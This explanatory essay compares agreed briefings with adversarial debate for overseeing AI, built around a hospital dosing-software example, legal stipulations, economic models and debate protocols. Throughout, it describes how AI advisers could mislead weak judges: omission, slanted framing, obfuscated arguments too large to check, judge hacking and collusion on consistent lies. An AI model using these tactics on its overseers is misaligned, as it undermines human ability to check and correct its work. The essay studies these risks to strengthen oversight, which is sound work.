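# Agreed neutral briefings versus adversarial argument for overseeing AI

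## The judge's problem and two ways to brief a judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers often describe it in terms of judges and advisers. A weak judge is a person or AI model that must decide a question on which its advisers know more, or can do more, than it can. An adviser is any expert, party or AI model that informs the judge. Since the judge cannot redo the work, much depends on how the advisers brief it. The two main ways are an agreed account, which is a description of the facts that the advisers settle together before giving it to the judge, and adversarial presentation, in which each adviser selects and argues the material that favours its own side. Courts have long used both, while AI researchers have mostly studied adversarial presentation, in the form of debates between models.

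An agreed briefing can leave out one side's spin, but it can also leave out the one fact the judge needs. It is hard to tell in advance which will happen.

### Why judges of AI work are weak

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of training AI well with limited human supervision. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from supervisors' limited attention to their limited ability, describing systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

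This is easiest to see in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's share was above 80% in May 2026. An automated reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, now checks each proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic found that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site and missed the rest.

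Other companies are in a similar position. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they fit what the labs report about themselves.

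A judge can therefore be knowledgeable and still weak, like a senior programmer who has one free afternoon to review ten thousand changed lines of code. Asking the AI for its reasons does not help much. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start with a user who receives an argument that the user could not have produced, and observe that reading it does not by itself show whether to accept the claim.

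Sometimes a verdict only decides whether a single output is accepted. In training, developers can also turn verdicts into rewards, scores that push a model towards whatever outputs earned them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) treats producing this training signal as the job of an oversight procedure. (LLMs, large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. A model in training may also learn to win approval without being right by exploiting the judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through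 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### The procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as an adversarial method for overseeing AI. Two AI models argue for different answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that the exchange narrows a large question to a step small enough for the judge to check. Elasky and colleagues use a variant in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it, so the two advisers can end up on the same side without negotiating. In an agreed account, the advisers instead settle the text together, and the judge sees only what they agreed on.

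Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for one answer with no opponent. Kenton and colleagues assign their consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability; in the "open" version, the consultant chooses. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in something like a consultancy, so a new kind of briefing has to outperform consultancy to be an improvement. Kenton and colleagues concede that the version with assigned answers is a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. They also have the judge answer without an adviser, to test whether the briefing helped at all.

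A neutral expert chosen by the judge is also a single adviser, but has no assigned answer to defend. Courts sometimes appoint such experts instead of leaving the choice to the parties. The expert's neutrality depends on whom the judge selects. An agreed account may come from advisers who each have a side, and any neutrality it has comes from the requirement that each accept the other's wording.

A briefing can also combine agreement and argument. The advisers write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why, and then argue only about the disputes. Done well, this exposes the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.

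A stipulation is the closest thing in law to an agreed account. It is a formal agreement between opposing parties to treat a fact as true, so that neither has to prove it. Suppose a pedestrian sues a delivery company after one of its vans hits her. Both sides agree that the driver worked for the company and was on shift. The judge reads this to the jury, nobody has to call a payroll clerk to prove it, and the trial goes straight to whether the driver was careless. Nolo's *stipulation*, a plain-language definition from a legal publisher, similarly describes jurors being told to accept the agreed facts as undisputed.

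How firmly a stipulation binds jurors depends on the court. The Ninth Circuit's *Stipulations of Fact*, a model instruction for civil juries in federal courts in the western US, tells jurors that they "must therefore treat these facts as having been proved". New Jersey Courts' *Stipulations* (2005), a model instruction for that state's criminal juries, lets jurors reject even undisputed facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Stipulated Testimony* also distinguishes between agreeing that a witness would say something and agreeing that it is true. Two AI reviewers can blur this distinction if they treat agreement that the developer's test log records no failures as agreement that the program has none.

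### A change to a dosing program

Suppose a hospital uses a program that proposes antibiotic doses. The kidneys clear the drug, so patients with weak kidneys need less of it, and the program bases each dose on the patient's latest kidney test. An AI coding agent has rewritten the calculation. The hospital ran both versions on the records of 2,000 past patients, and the two doses were within 5% of each other for 1,990 of them.

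The new version also handles patients with no recent kidney test differently. The old version stopped and displayed a request for a test, while the new one uses the last result on file, however old. All 2,000 records in the trial run included a recent test, so the run did not test this change.

The hospital manager who must accept or refuse the change is neither a programmer nor a pharmacist. Two AI reviewers, A and B, have read the code and the test results. The procedure determines what the manager receives from them.

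| Procedure | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Agreed account | One page that both reviewers endorse. Doses matched to within 5% for 1,990 of 2,000 past patients. With no recent kidney test, the new version uses the last result on file. No record in the trial run lacked a recent test. |
| Adversarial presentation | Two pages. Reviewer A recommends acceptance, because doses matched in 99.5% of cases and staff will face fewer interruptions. Reviewer B recommends refusal, because the program may set a dose from a year-old kidney test and nobody has tried that out. |
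| Consultancy | Reviewer A's page, plus A's replies to whatever the manager thinks of asking. |
| Neutral expert | A page by a specialist in dosing software whom the manager picked, with the specialist's own account of the change and its risks. |
| Agreement, then argument | The agreed page, followed by one dispute: how often an old kidney result would be far enough out to cause an overdose, with each reviewer's estimate and reasons. |

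The agreed page in the table is good, but if its last two sentences were left out, the manager would have no way to tell that anything was missing.

### Four ways to mislead the manager

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading AI output by mechanism into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which covers true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. It defines deception as output that systematically produces false beliefs, regardless of intent, so the definition also covers a reviewer that misleads as a by-product of its training.

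All three could happen in the dosing case. A reviewer could falsely write that the program still stops when a kidney test is missing. It could fail to mention missing tests. Or it could write, truthfully, that the new version "no longer interrupts staff and draws on the patient's existing record".

Researchers know far more about fabrication than about omission or distortion. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and found that all 50 covered fabrication, nine covered omission, and three touched on distortion. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for omission and slant. It gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for two summaries, one with neutral instructions and one on behalf of an institution with a goal such as getting more people to sign up. Across 160 scenarios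 and 12 model configurations, the institutional goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even the model whose selection shifted most tilted by less than a tenth of one fact per summary. However, the wording shifted in the institution's favour for all 12, so that a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900", and favourable facts tended to move towards the top.

The study by Giannouris and colleagues is too limited to show that AI advisers seldom omit things. It used a short list of six facts, so leaving one out was conspicuous. A reviewer of a large code change has to choose from hundreds of facts that nobody has listed. The study also measured only the summaries, not their effect on anyone's decision.

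The fourth way to mislead a judge, which comes from the theory of debate, is to make an argument too complex to check. Suppose a reviewer offers a 300-step argument that no patient can ever receive an unsafe dose, and one step is wrong. A manager who correctly checks ten random steps has a one in thirty chance of finding the error. An opponent ought to do better by pointing to it. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to a single inference, though they worried that a person might lose track of a long debate even if each step could be checked alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a worse case, the obfuscated argument. One debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly. Both debaters know there is a mistake, but finding it would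 take an infeasible amount of computation, such as factoring a very large number. The opponent can then truthfully say that the argument is flawed but can't show the judge where.

The two kinds of briefing seem to guard against different faults. An agreed account seems better at preventing slanted wording, since reviewer B would be unlikely to sign a sentence that presents the missing safety stop as a convenience. Adversarial briefing would give the manager two slanted accounts, and it isn't obvious that together they would give an accurate picture. But adversarial briefing seems better at preventing omissions. Reviewer B, arguing for refusal, has every reason to bring up the missing kidney tests if B noticed them, while reviewers who need a common text may drop the point because they can't agree how to word it.

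It is less clear which procedure handles false statements better. A reviewer can refuse to endorse a false statement or can attack it in front of the manager, but the attack only helps if the manager can tell which reviewer is right. If both reviewers have misread the code in the same way, neither procedure exposes the mistake. For the argument that nobody can check, the reviewers could at most agree to state that neither has verified it, which may be more useful to the manager than hearing them argue confidently.

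These are guesses based on how the procedures work, and few studies directly test an agreed briefing by AI advisers. The closest is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of AI models that had given different answers either debated or worked together towards a common answer. Jiang and colleagues call the main danger the agreement trap, in which the advisers converge on a wrong answer and the judge tends to adopt it. However, the judge in this experiment read a transcript of the discussion rather than a page of settled facts, and the models were trying to agree on the answer itself, which in the dosing case would be the manager's decision. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they did not train any model on the judge's verdicts.

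Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so much of the evidence has to come from courts, economic theory and related AI protocols, above all debate. None of it transfers cleanly, because expert witnesses are people with careers to protect, economic models simplify what advisers know and want, and most debate experiments contain no agreed account.

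## The case for letting each side argue

The case for adversarial argument depends on each adviser having something to gain by exposing the other's lies and omissions, and on the judge recognising when this has happened. The advisers need not be honest. Computer scientists have worked out what such a contest could achieve with very capable debaters, and economists have studied the case of self-interested ones.

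### How a debate should work

*AI safety via debate* defines a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge then picks the model that said the most useful true thing. The rules don't assign sides, and both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false position, whereas a trial lawyer might have to.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying model will usually lose, and training should push both models to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a given setting.

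Suppose two models argue before a judge about where a traveller should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The full case for the right answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies. The debate follows a single branch to its end, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both models always pick their best available reply, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go, count the score and learn who is probably stronger without understanding the moves.

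A counting problem shows how much work debate saves the judge. Suppose debater A claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge has no time to count. A must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and since the two figures have to add up to 169, at least one is false. B points to a half with a false count, A splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and whether that one number is prime. For a range up to a billion, the debate takes about thirty rounds.

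*AI safety via debate* generalizes this. If both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. (This class of problems is called PSPACE. "Modest" and "reasonable" mean that the requirement grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question.) In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge also needs to read very little. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation and the other names one step as wrong, so the judge looks only at that step and its inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits.

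Both results, however, assume the best possible play by debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, B has to be able to count the primes to know which half contains the lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, instead of focusing on one part. For a piece of software, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

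### What silence tells the judge

Economists reached the problem by studying courts, regulation and lobbying. In many of their models, an adviser can hide evidence but can't forge it, so the judge can learn something from what an adviser does not show.

The hospital manager must accept or refuse a change to the dosing program. Suppose that half of all such changes are unsafe, and that one decisive test would reveal which. Reviewer A wants the change accepted and has an 80% chance of having run the test. A shows a good result and hides a bad one. Over 100 such changes, A shows a good result 40 times and stays silent 60 times. Fifty of those 60 changes are unsafe, so when A is silent, the manager should raise the estimated chance that the change is unsafe from 50% to 83%.

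We can now add reviewer B, who wants the change refused and has the same 80% chance of having run the test, independently of A. A shows the good results and B shows the bad ones. Both are silent in only 20 cases, and half of those are unsafe.

| Who briefs the manager | Cases with no result shown | Mistakes if the manager draws the right inference from silence | Mistakes if the manager treats silence as no news and tosses a coin |
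|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 in 100 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B, on opposite sides | 20 in 100 | 10 | 10 |

The shrewd manager gains nothing from the second reviewer, but the other manager now makes a third as many mistakes, without having to reason about anyone's motives. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) describes this pattern. Competition between advisers may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what the advisers want. Otherwise, competition is not enough in general, but it can substitute for knowledge and sophistication when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

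Probably the best argument for having each side argue when overseeing AI is that a judge can learn much more from a test that one side fails to mention than from one missing from an agreed account. This matters because a weak judge often doesn't know which tests an adviser could have run. If an agreed account omits a test, it may be that neither reviewer ran it or that they agreed to leave it out.

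### A contest or an investigator

The manager could instead ask one neutral specialist to investigate the change and report the findings. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares a contest between two parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. He finds the contest strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when neither side proves anything.

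Changing the numbers shows how this can work. Suppose A has a 90% chance of having run the test, B a 70% chance and the specialist an 80% chance. The specialist leaves 20 cases in 100 undecided, and the manager gets half of those wrong, making 10 mistakes. The two reviewers are also both silent in 20 cases, but 15 of those changes are unsafe, because A would usually have had a good result to show if there had been one. A manager who puts the burden of proof on A, and so refuses whenever both are silent, makes only 5 mistakes. In the working-paper version, Shin explains the advantage by increasing returns, meaning that each further improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's information. In the example, giving A a 100% chance and B a 60% chance keeps the average the same and eliminates the mistakes.

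However, the manager has to know which reviewer is better informed. A manager who puts the burden of proof on B, and accepts the change when both reviewers are silent, makes 15 mistakes and would have done better with the specialist.

So far the advisers either have the test result or don't. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who would make the effort to find it. Suppose the manager can't observe how hard a reviewer works and can only tie the reward to the decision. A neutral reviewer who finds one good reason for the change and one against it leaves the manager undecided, just as if the reviewer had found nothing. So after finding one reason, the reviewer gains little by looking for an opposing one and may even prefer to hide it. Two advocates avoid this problem because each is rewarded when the decision goes their way, so when one finds something, the other has a stronger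 incentive to keep looking. This seems relevant to AI advisers, whose effort is hard to observe, though it matters what else such rewards teach them.

Other economists are less sure that adversarial argument is better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither procedure is better in every case. In their model, the court works from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, while the investigator averages a sample. Suppose ten trial runs estimate how many patients would receive an overdose. Nine estimates are spread evenly between 1% and 2%, and one outlier is 9%. If A presents the 1% estimate and B presents the 9%, a manager who splits the difference arrives at 5%, while the average of all ten is about 2.3%. If the results were spread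 evenly between two limits with no outlier, splitting the difference would usually be more accurate than averaging. To choose the more accurate procedure, the manager would have to know in advance which kind of evidence to expect.

### When the premises fail

All of this needs evidence that the judge can trust. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a coin toss, where two debaters can't usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads if nobody shows it. The same paper describes a game in which two people, A and B, argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one genuine pixel. If A says a certain pixel is green and B doesn't reveal it to prove otherwise, B has in effect conceded the point. The judge can infer this only because B could not fake a pixel. In the dosing case, the manager would need test logs that neither reviewer could edit, or some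 way of running the test again.

A judge can sometimes cope with false evidence if lying is expensive. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a claim for damages in which both parties know the true amount and can exaggerate it, but bigger exaggerations cost more. The party that testifies exaggerates by a predictable margin, which the judge subtracts to find the true amount. If neither party testifies, the judge can infer that the true amount is close to what one would have guessed beforehand. But this depends on the judge knowing what lying costs, and an AI model may be able to write a false test log as easily as a true one. Even in this model, an arbiter who decides whom to hear does better than adversarial argument when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal.

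Cross-examination can expose a party that is hiding evidence, but it can also make an honest party look evasive. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a court that has seen one genuine piece of evidence and suspects that the party is hiding a second. In this model, cross-examination without a right of reply shifts some of the court's errors from one side to the other without reducing them. It also gives both parties less reason to gather evidence, so the court ends up less informed. If the party can repair its testimony afterwards, the court learns more from what it has heard, but some of the disincentive to gather evidence remains.

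True evidence can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) restricted AI debaters to the facts of detective stories. Rhetorical tricks still moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A debater can also steer the judge while arguing for the correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims, and can choose among them to serve another purpose. Reviewer B might win an honest argument about the kidney tests with examples that also steer the manager towards a rival supplier's program.

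The advisers also have to be real opponents. Debate tries to guarantee this through scoring, since only one side can win. *AI safety via debate* warns against rewarding both models for appearing honest, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. But a score doesn't rule out a shared interest in something else. If B in the disclosure example secretly wants the change accepted too, no reviewer ever shows a bad result, and the manager who tosses a coin makes 26 mistakes in 100 instead of 10. (A manager who knew about B's preference and refused whenever both were silent would make only two.)

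*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes only that the user's interests are approximately a weighted mix of the advisers' interests, which is a weaker condition than direct opposition. A manager who cares about both safety and speed could then use one adviser that cares only about safety and another that cares only about speed. The condition fails if every adviser wants the hospital to keep buying AI-written software, because no weighting of their interests matches the manager's.

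In court, the two sides often have very different means. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that under adversarial procedure, how much each party investigates depends mainly on its own wealth, which can create large inequalities, whereas under inquisitorial procedure the state can control all the spending. AI debate can easily equalize the two sides' means by having two copies of the same model argue, but one copy can still face a much harder task than the other.

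### Arguments too large to check

Building a flawed argument can be much easier than finding the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in debates they ran between people on physics questions. They had found rules against simpler tricks. For instance, if a debater tries to change the meaning of an ambiguous claim halfway through, the opponent can question a copy of that debater saved earlier, which doesn't know what has been said since. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

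In their recipe for making one, a debater with a doubtful answer to defend picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. The debater never has to know which claims are false, so questioning won't reveal them.

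A long dishonest argument with a hidden flaw looks to the judge just like an honest argument under attack from a liar. In both cases, one side says that the argument is very probably sound, and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The steps the judge checks are always correct in the honest case and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought that many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write out reasons that a layperson could verify.

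*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds by changing who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge directly. The prover gains points for being right about the direction of an error, and the estimator loses the same number.

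Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is very probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. A dishonest prover who can't locate the flaw therefore gains almost nothing from it.

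An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every smaller claim it may have to defend and if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't cause a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is 4. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a majority of 50 out of 99, which a single bad study overturns, so ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100.

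The estimator can beat false arguments, on average over many questions, even when these conditions fail. But an honest prover who has only a fragile argument also loses, because the protocol can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. The proof constructs a good enough estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find one through training and hope that it is close enough. The computation the estimator needs also rises exponentially with the number of parts in each split. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how that preprint defined stability.

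Li and colleagues have since removed some of these limits. In their protocol, the second debater can win outright by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise it picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the claim of a two-thirds majority is a lie, at least a quarter of the supposedly supportive studies must be wrong or misreported, so a random pick has a one in four chance of hitting one. The chance falls to 1 in 1,024 through five layers of such claims. Being confident of catching the lie would therefore take thousands of debates, but checking every branch with 99 studies at each layer would take about 9.5 billion checks. The guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better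 on these problems without assuming something about how human judgments work.

Fragile arguments are common in safety work. A few bad records don't refute the claim that the new dosing program nearly always matches the old one, but a single faulty path through the code refutes the claim that no patient can ever receive an unsafe dose. Under either protocol, a reviewer who made the second claim could lose even if it were true. The reviewer might be able to rebuild the case from many overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. For claims that can't be made robust in this way, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests, at least in mathematics, asking for a proof that a computer can check.

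## The case for agreeing an account first

Debate protocols use a contest to find the one step that a judge should check. Cooperating advisers could point the judge to that step directly, which would be most useful when the judge has little time.

Suppose the hospital manager has an hour to decide on the new dosing program. The two reviewers' reports contain twenty claims in total, and each takes ten minutes to check. If the manager can't tell which claim is decisive, there is only a 30% chance of checking it within the hour. If the reviewers settle sixteen of the claims beforehand, the manager can check the other four and have twenty minutes to spare. This helps only if the decisive claim is among those four, or if the reviewers have settled it correctly.

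Adversarial advisers also have a reason to dispute things they don't doubt. Reviewer B might question whether the 2,000 trial records were typical of the hospital's patients, just because every extra doubt makes refusal look safer. Asking for an agreed account doesn't remove this incentive, since B can refuse to agree. But A can then ask what evidence would settle the question and offer to get it. If B raised the dispute only for show, B will probably have to drop it after a few such offers.

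Arguing to win can also hide the real point of difference. Sabien observes in *Double Crux*, a chapter in a reasoning-skills handbook, that people who want to win have a reason to conceal what their beliefs rest on, because an opponent would know where to attack. They might list the real reason among eleven and let the opponent waste time on the other ten. People know far better than their opponents which reasons their beliefs depend on, so two people who both want the truth can save a lot of effort by telling each other.

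It is less clear that AI models can identify their own cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model to split a forecasting question into four to eight sub-questions, pick out those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and state each of those as a neutral factual question with two contradictory answers. AI reviewers could brief a manager in the same format, if the cruxes they name are the real ones.

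### How people settle facts together

In a planning or environmental dispute, each side often arrives with its own experts and its own facts. The Consensus Building Institute's *Joint fact finding in urban planning and environmental disputes* recommends joint fact-finding instead. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes how the parties first decide together which scientific and technical questions matter, and then how to answer them. They commission studies from experts they all trust, and receive and assess the results together. For example, residents and a company disputing an incinerator might first agree to find out how much soot reaches the nearby school, and then choose a laboratory to measure it.

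The Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Joint fact finding* recommends that a government body convene the process, and allows several days for it. It has the convener state at the outset that the participants must reach an agreement, for example on what the findings mean for policy. The MIT group expects people with different values to interpret the same data differently, and hopes only for a common understanding of the situation. The MIT version seems safer for a weak judge, because people who must agree on a policy may be tempted to fudge the facts that stand in the way.

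Deliberative Polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what the public would think about an issue after learning more about it. The organisers first poll a random sample of people. An advisory committee representing different points of view sets the agenda and produces briefing materials that aim to give a balanced account of the debate (Fishkin, 2018). According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers also publish these materials. The participants then meet for a weekend, work out questions in small groups with trained moderators, and put them to competing experts and politicians. Finally, the organisers poll the participants again.

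The committee members only have to agree that the briefing presents each side's case fairly, not on who is right. The experts can argue about their remaining disagreements in front of the participants. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Q&A America in One Room Climate Change* reports that participants give such briefings very high ratings, although a highly rated briefing may still leave things out.

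Scientists who disagree can use adversarial collaboration, in which they design a test together before either knows the result. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used it to study a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

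Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them misread the word "and", since an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers everyone in either group. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted the error would remain. Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a category, and different students judged each category.

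| Experiment | Other categories each student judged | Average estimate for "bank tellers" | Average estimate for Hertwig's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five, which students also had to rank | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The first result favoured Kahneman. Hertwig suspected that the extra category was affecting the answers, and when he removed it, the error disappeared. Kahneman then added more categories, and the error came back. None of the three had expected this. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people didn't rely on the stereotype under some of the experimental conditions. They still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later published a replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate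 conjunction bias*, whose title suggests a conclusion closer to Kahneman's.

The rules that Mellers and colleagues recommend would suit advisers who don't trust each other. The rivals say beforehand which results would change their minds, and the arbiter records their predictions so that nobody can misremember them later. After the first study, each side may propose one more. The arbiter keeps the data and can write the account of the dispute, the results and the agreed conclusions, while each rival adds a separate discussion of limited length. If one rival refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. Neither can therefore veto an unwelcome result. (The method was older than Mellers and colleagues believed. The *Erratum* (2001) to their article credits Edwin Locke, who had worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.)

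Double crux is a method for two people to work through a disagreement without an arbiter. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which developed it, uses the example of a disagreement about whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. The two people begin by defining their terms and choosing specific cases. Each then separately lists beliefs that, if false, would change their mind, and they compare lists. They look for a statement that they disagree about and that both their positions depend on, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Each imagines the statement turning out true and then false, to check that their opinion would change. If they can't test the statement, they look for another one that their views on the first depend on.

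They succeed when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about uniforms. In the dosing case, the reviewers might agree that the manager should accept the change if old kidney results would cause an overdose in fewer than one patient in 100,000, and refuse it otherwise. The manager then only has to find out how often old results would cause an overdose.

The technique requires both people to want the truth. CFAR admits that some disagreements have no single crux, because someone might hold a view for eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Sabien acknowledges that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". Jiang and colleagues drew on it for their AI protocol.

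| Method | Who takes part | Who drafts | Who can block what | What the decision-maker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fact-finding | The parties, a convener and experts | The experts | Any party can reject an expert it doesn't trust | Studies that every party helped to commission |
| Deliberative Polling | A committee of rival interests, then a random sample of the public | The committee | Committee members can object to a slanted passage before the sample sees it | For the sample, a briefing on each side's case; for officials, the poll results |
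| Adversarial collaboration | Rival scientists and an arbiter | The arbiter, with a separate discussion by each rival | Either rival can reject the first test, but neither can suppress its result | Predictions, results, agreed conclusions and remaining disagreements |
| Double crux | Two people who disagree | Both together | Either can say that a proposed crux would not change their mind | An if-then statement and a fact to look up |

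### A mediator that writes for everyone

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to test whether an AI system can draft a text that a divided group will endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five, whose members never spoke to each other, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected statements through a simulated election. The members ranked the statements they received, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised versions.

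In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with a bonus for writing the statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. That margin is modest, the mediators were amateurs, and members could not criticise the mediators' drafts and see them revised.

Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a proposal. It rose by about eight percentage points over the full procedure, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement didn't change. So working on a common text seems to bring opinions closer in a way that exchanging views alone does not. The AI may not be the cause, however, since opinions also converged in rounds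 where the human mediator's statement won.

The statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of members were in the minority. Measured by where each statement stood between the two sides, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But members' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

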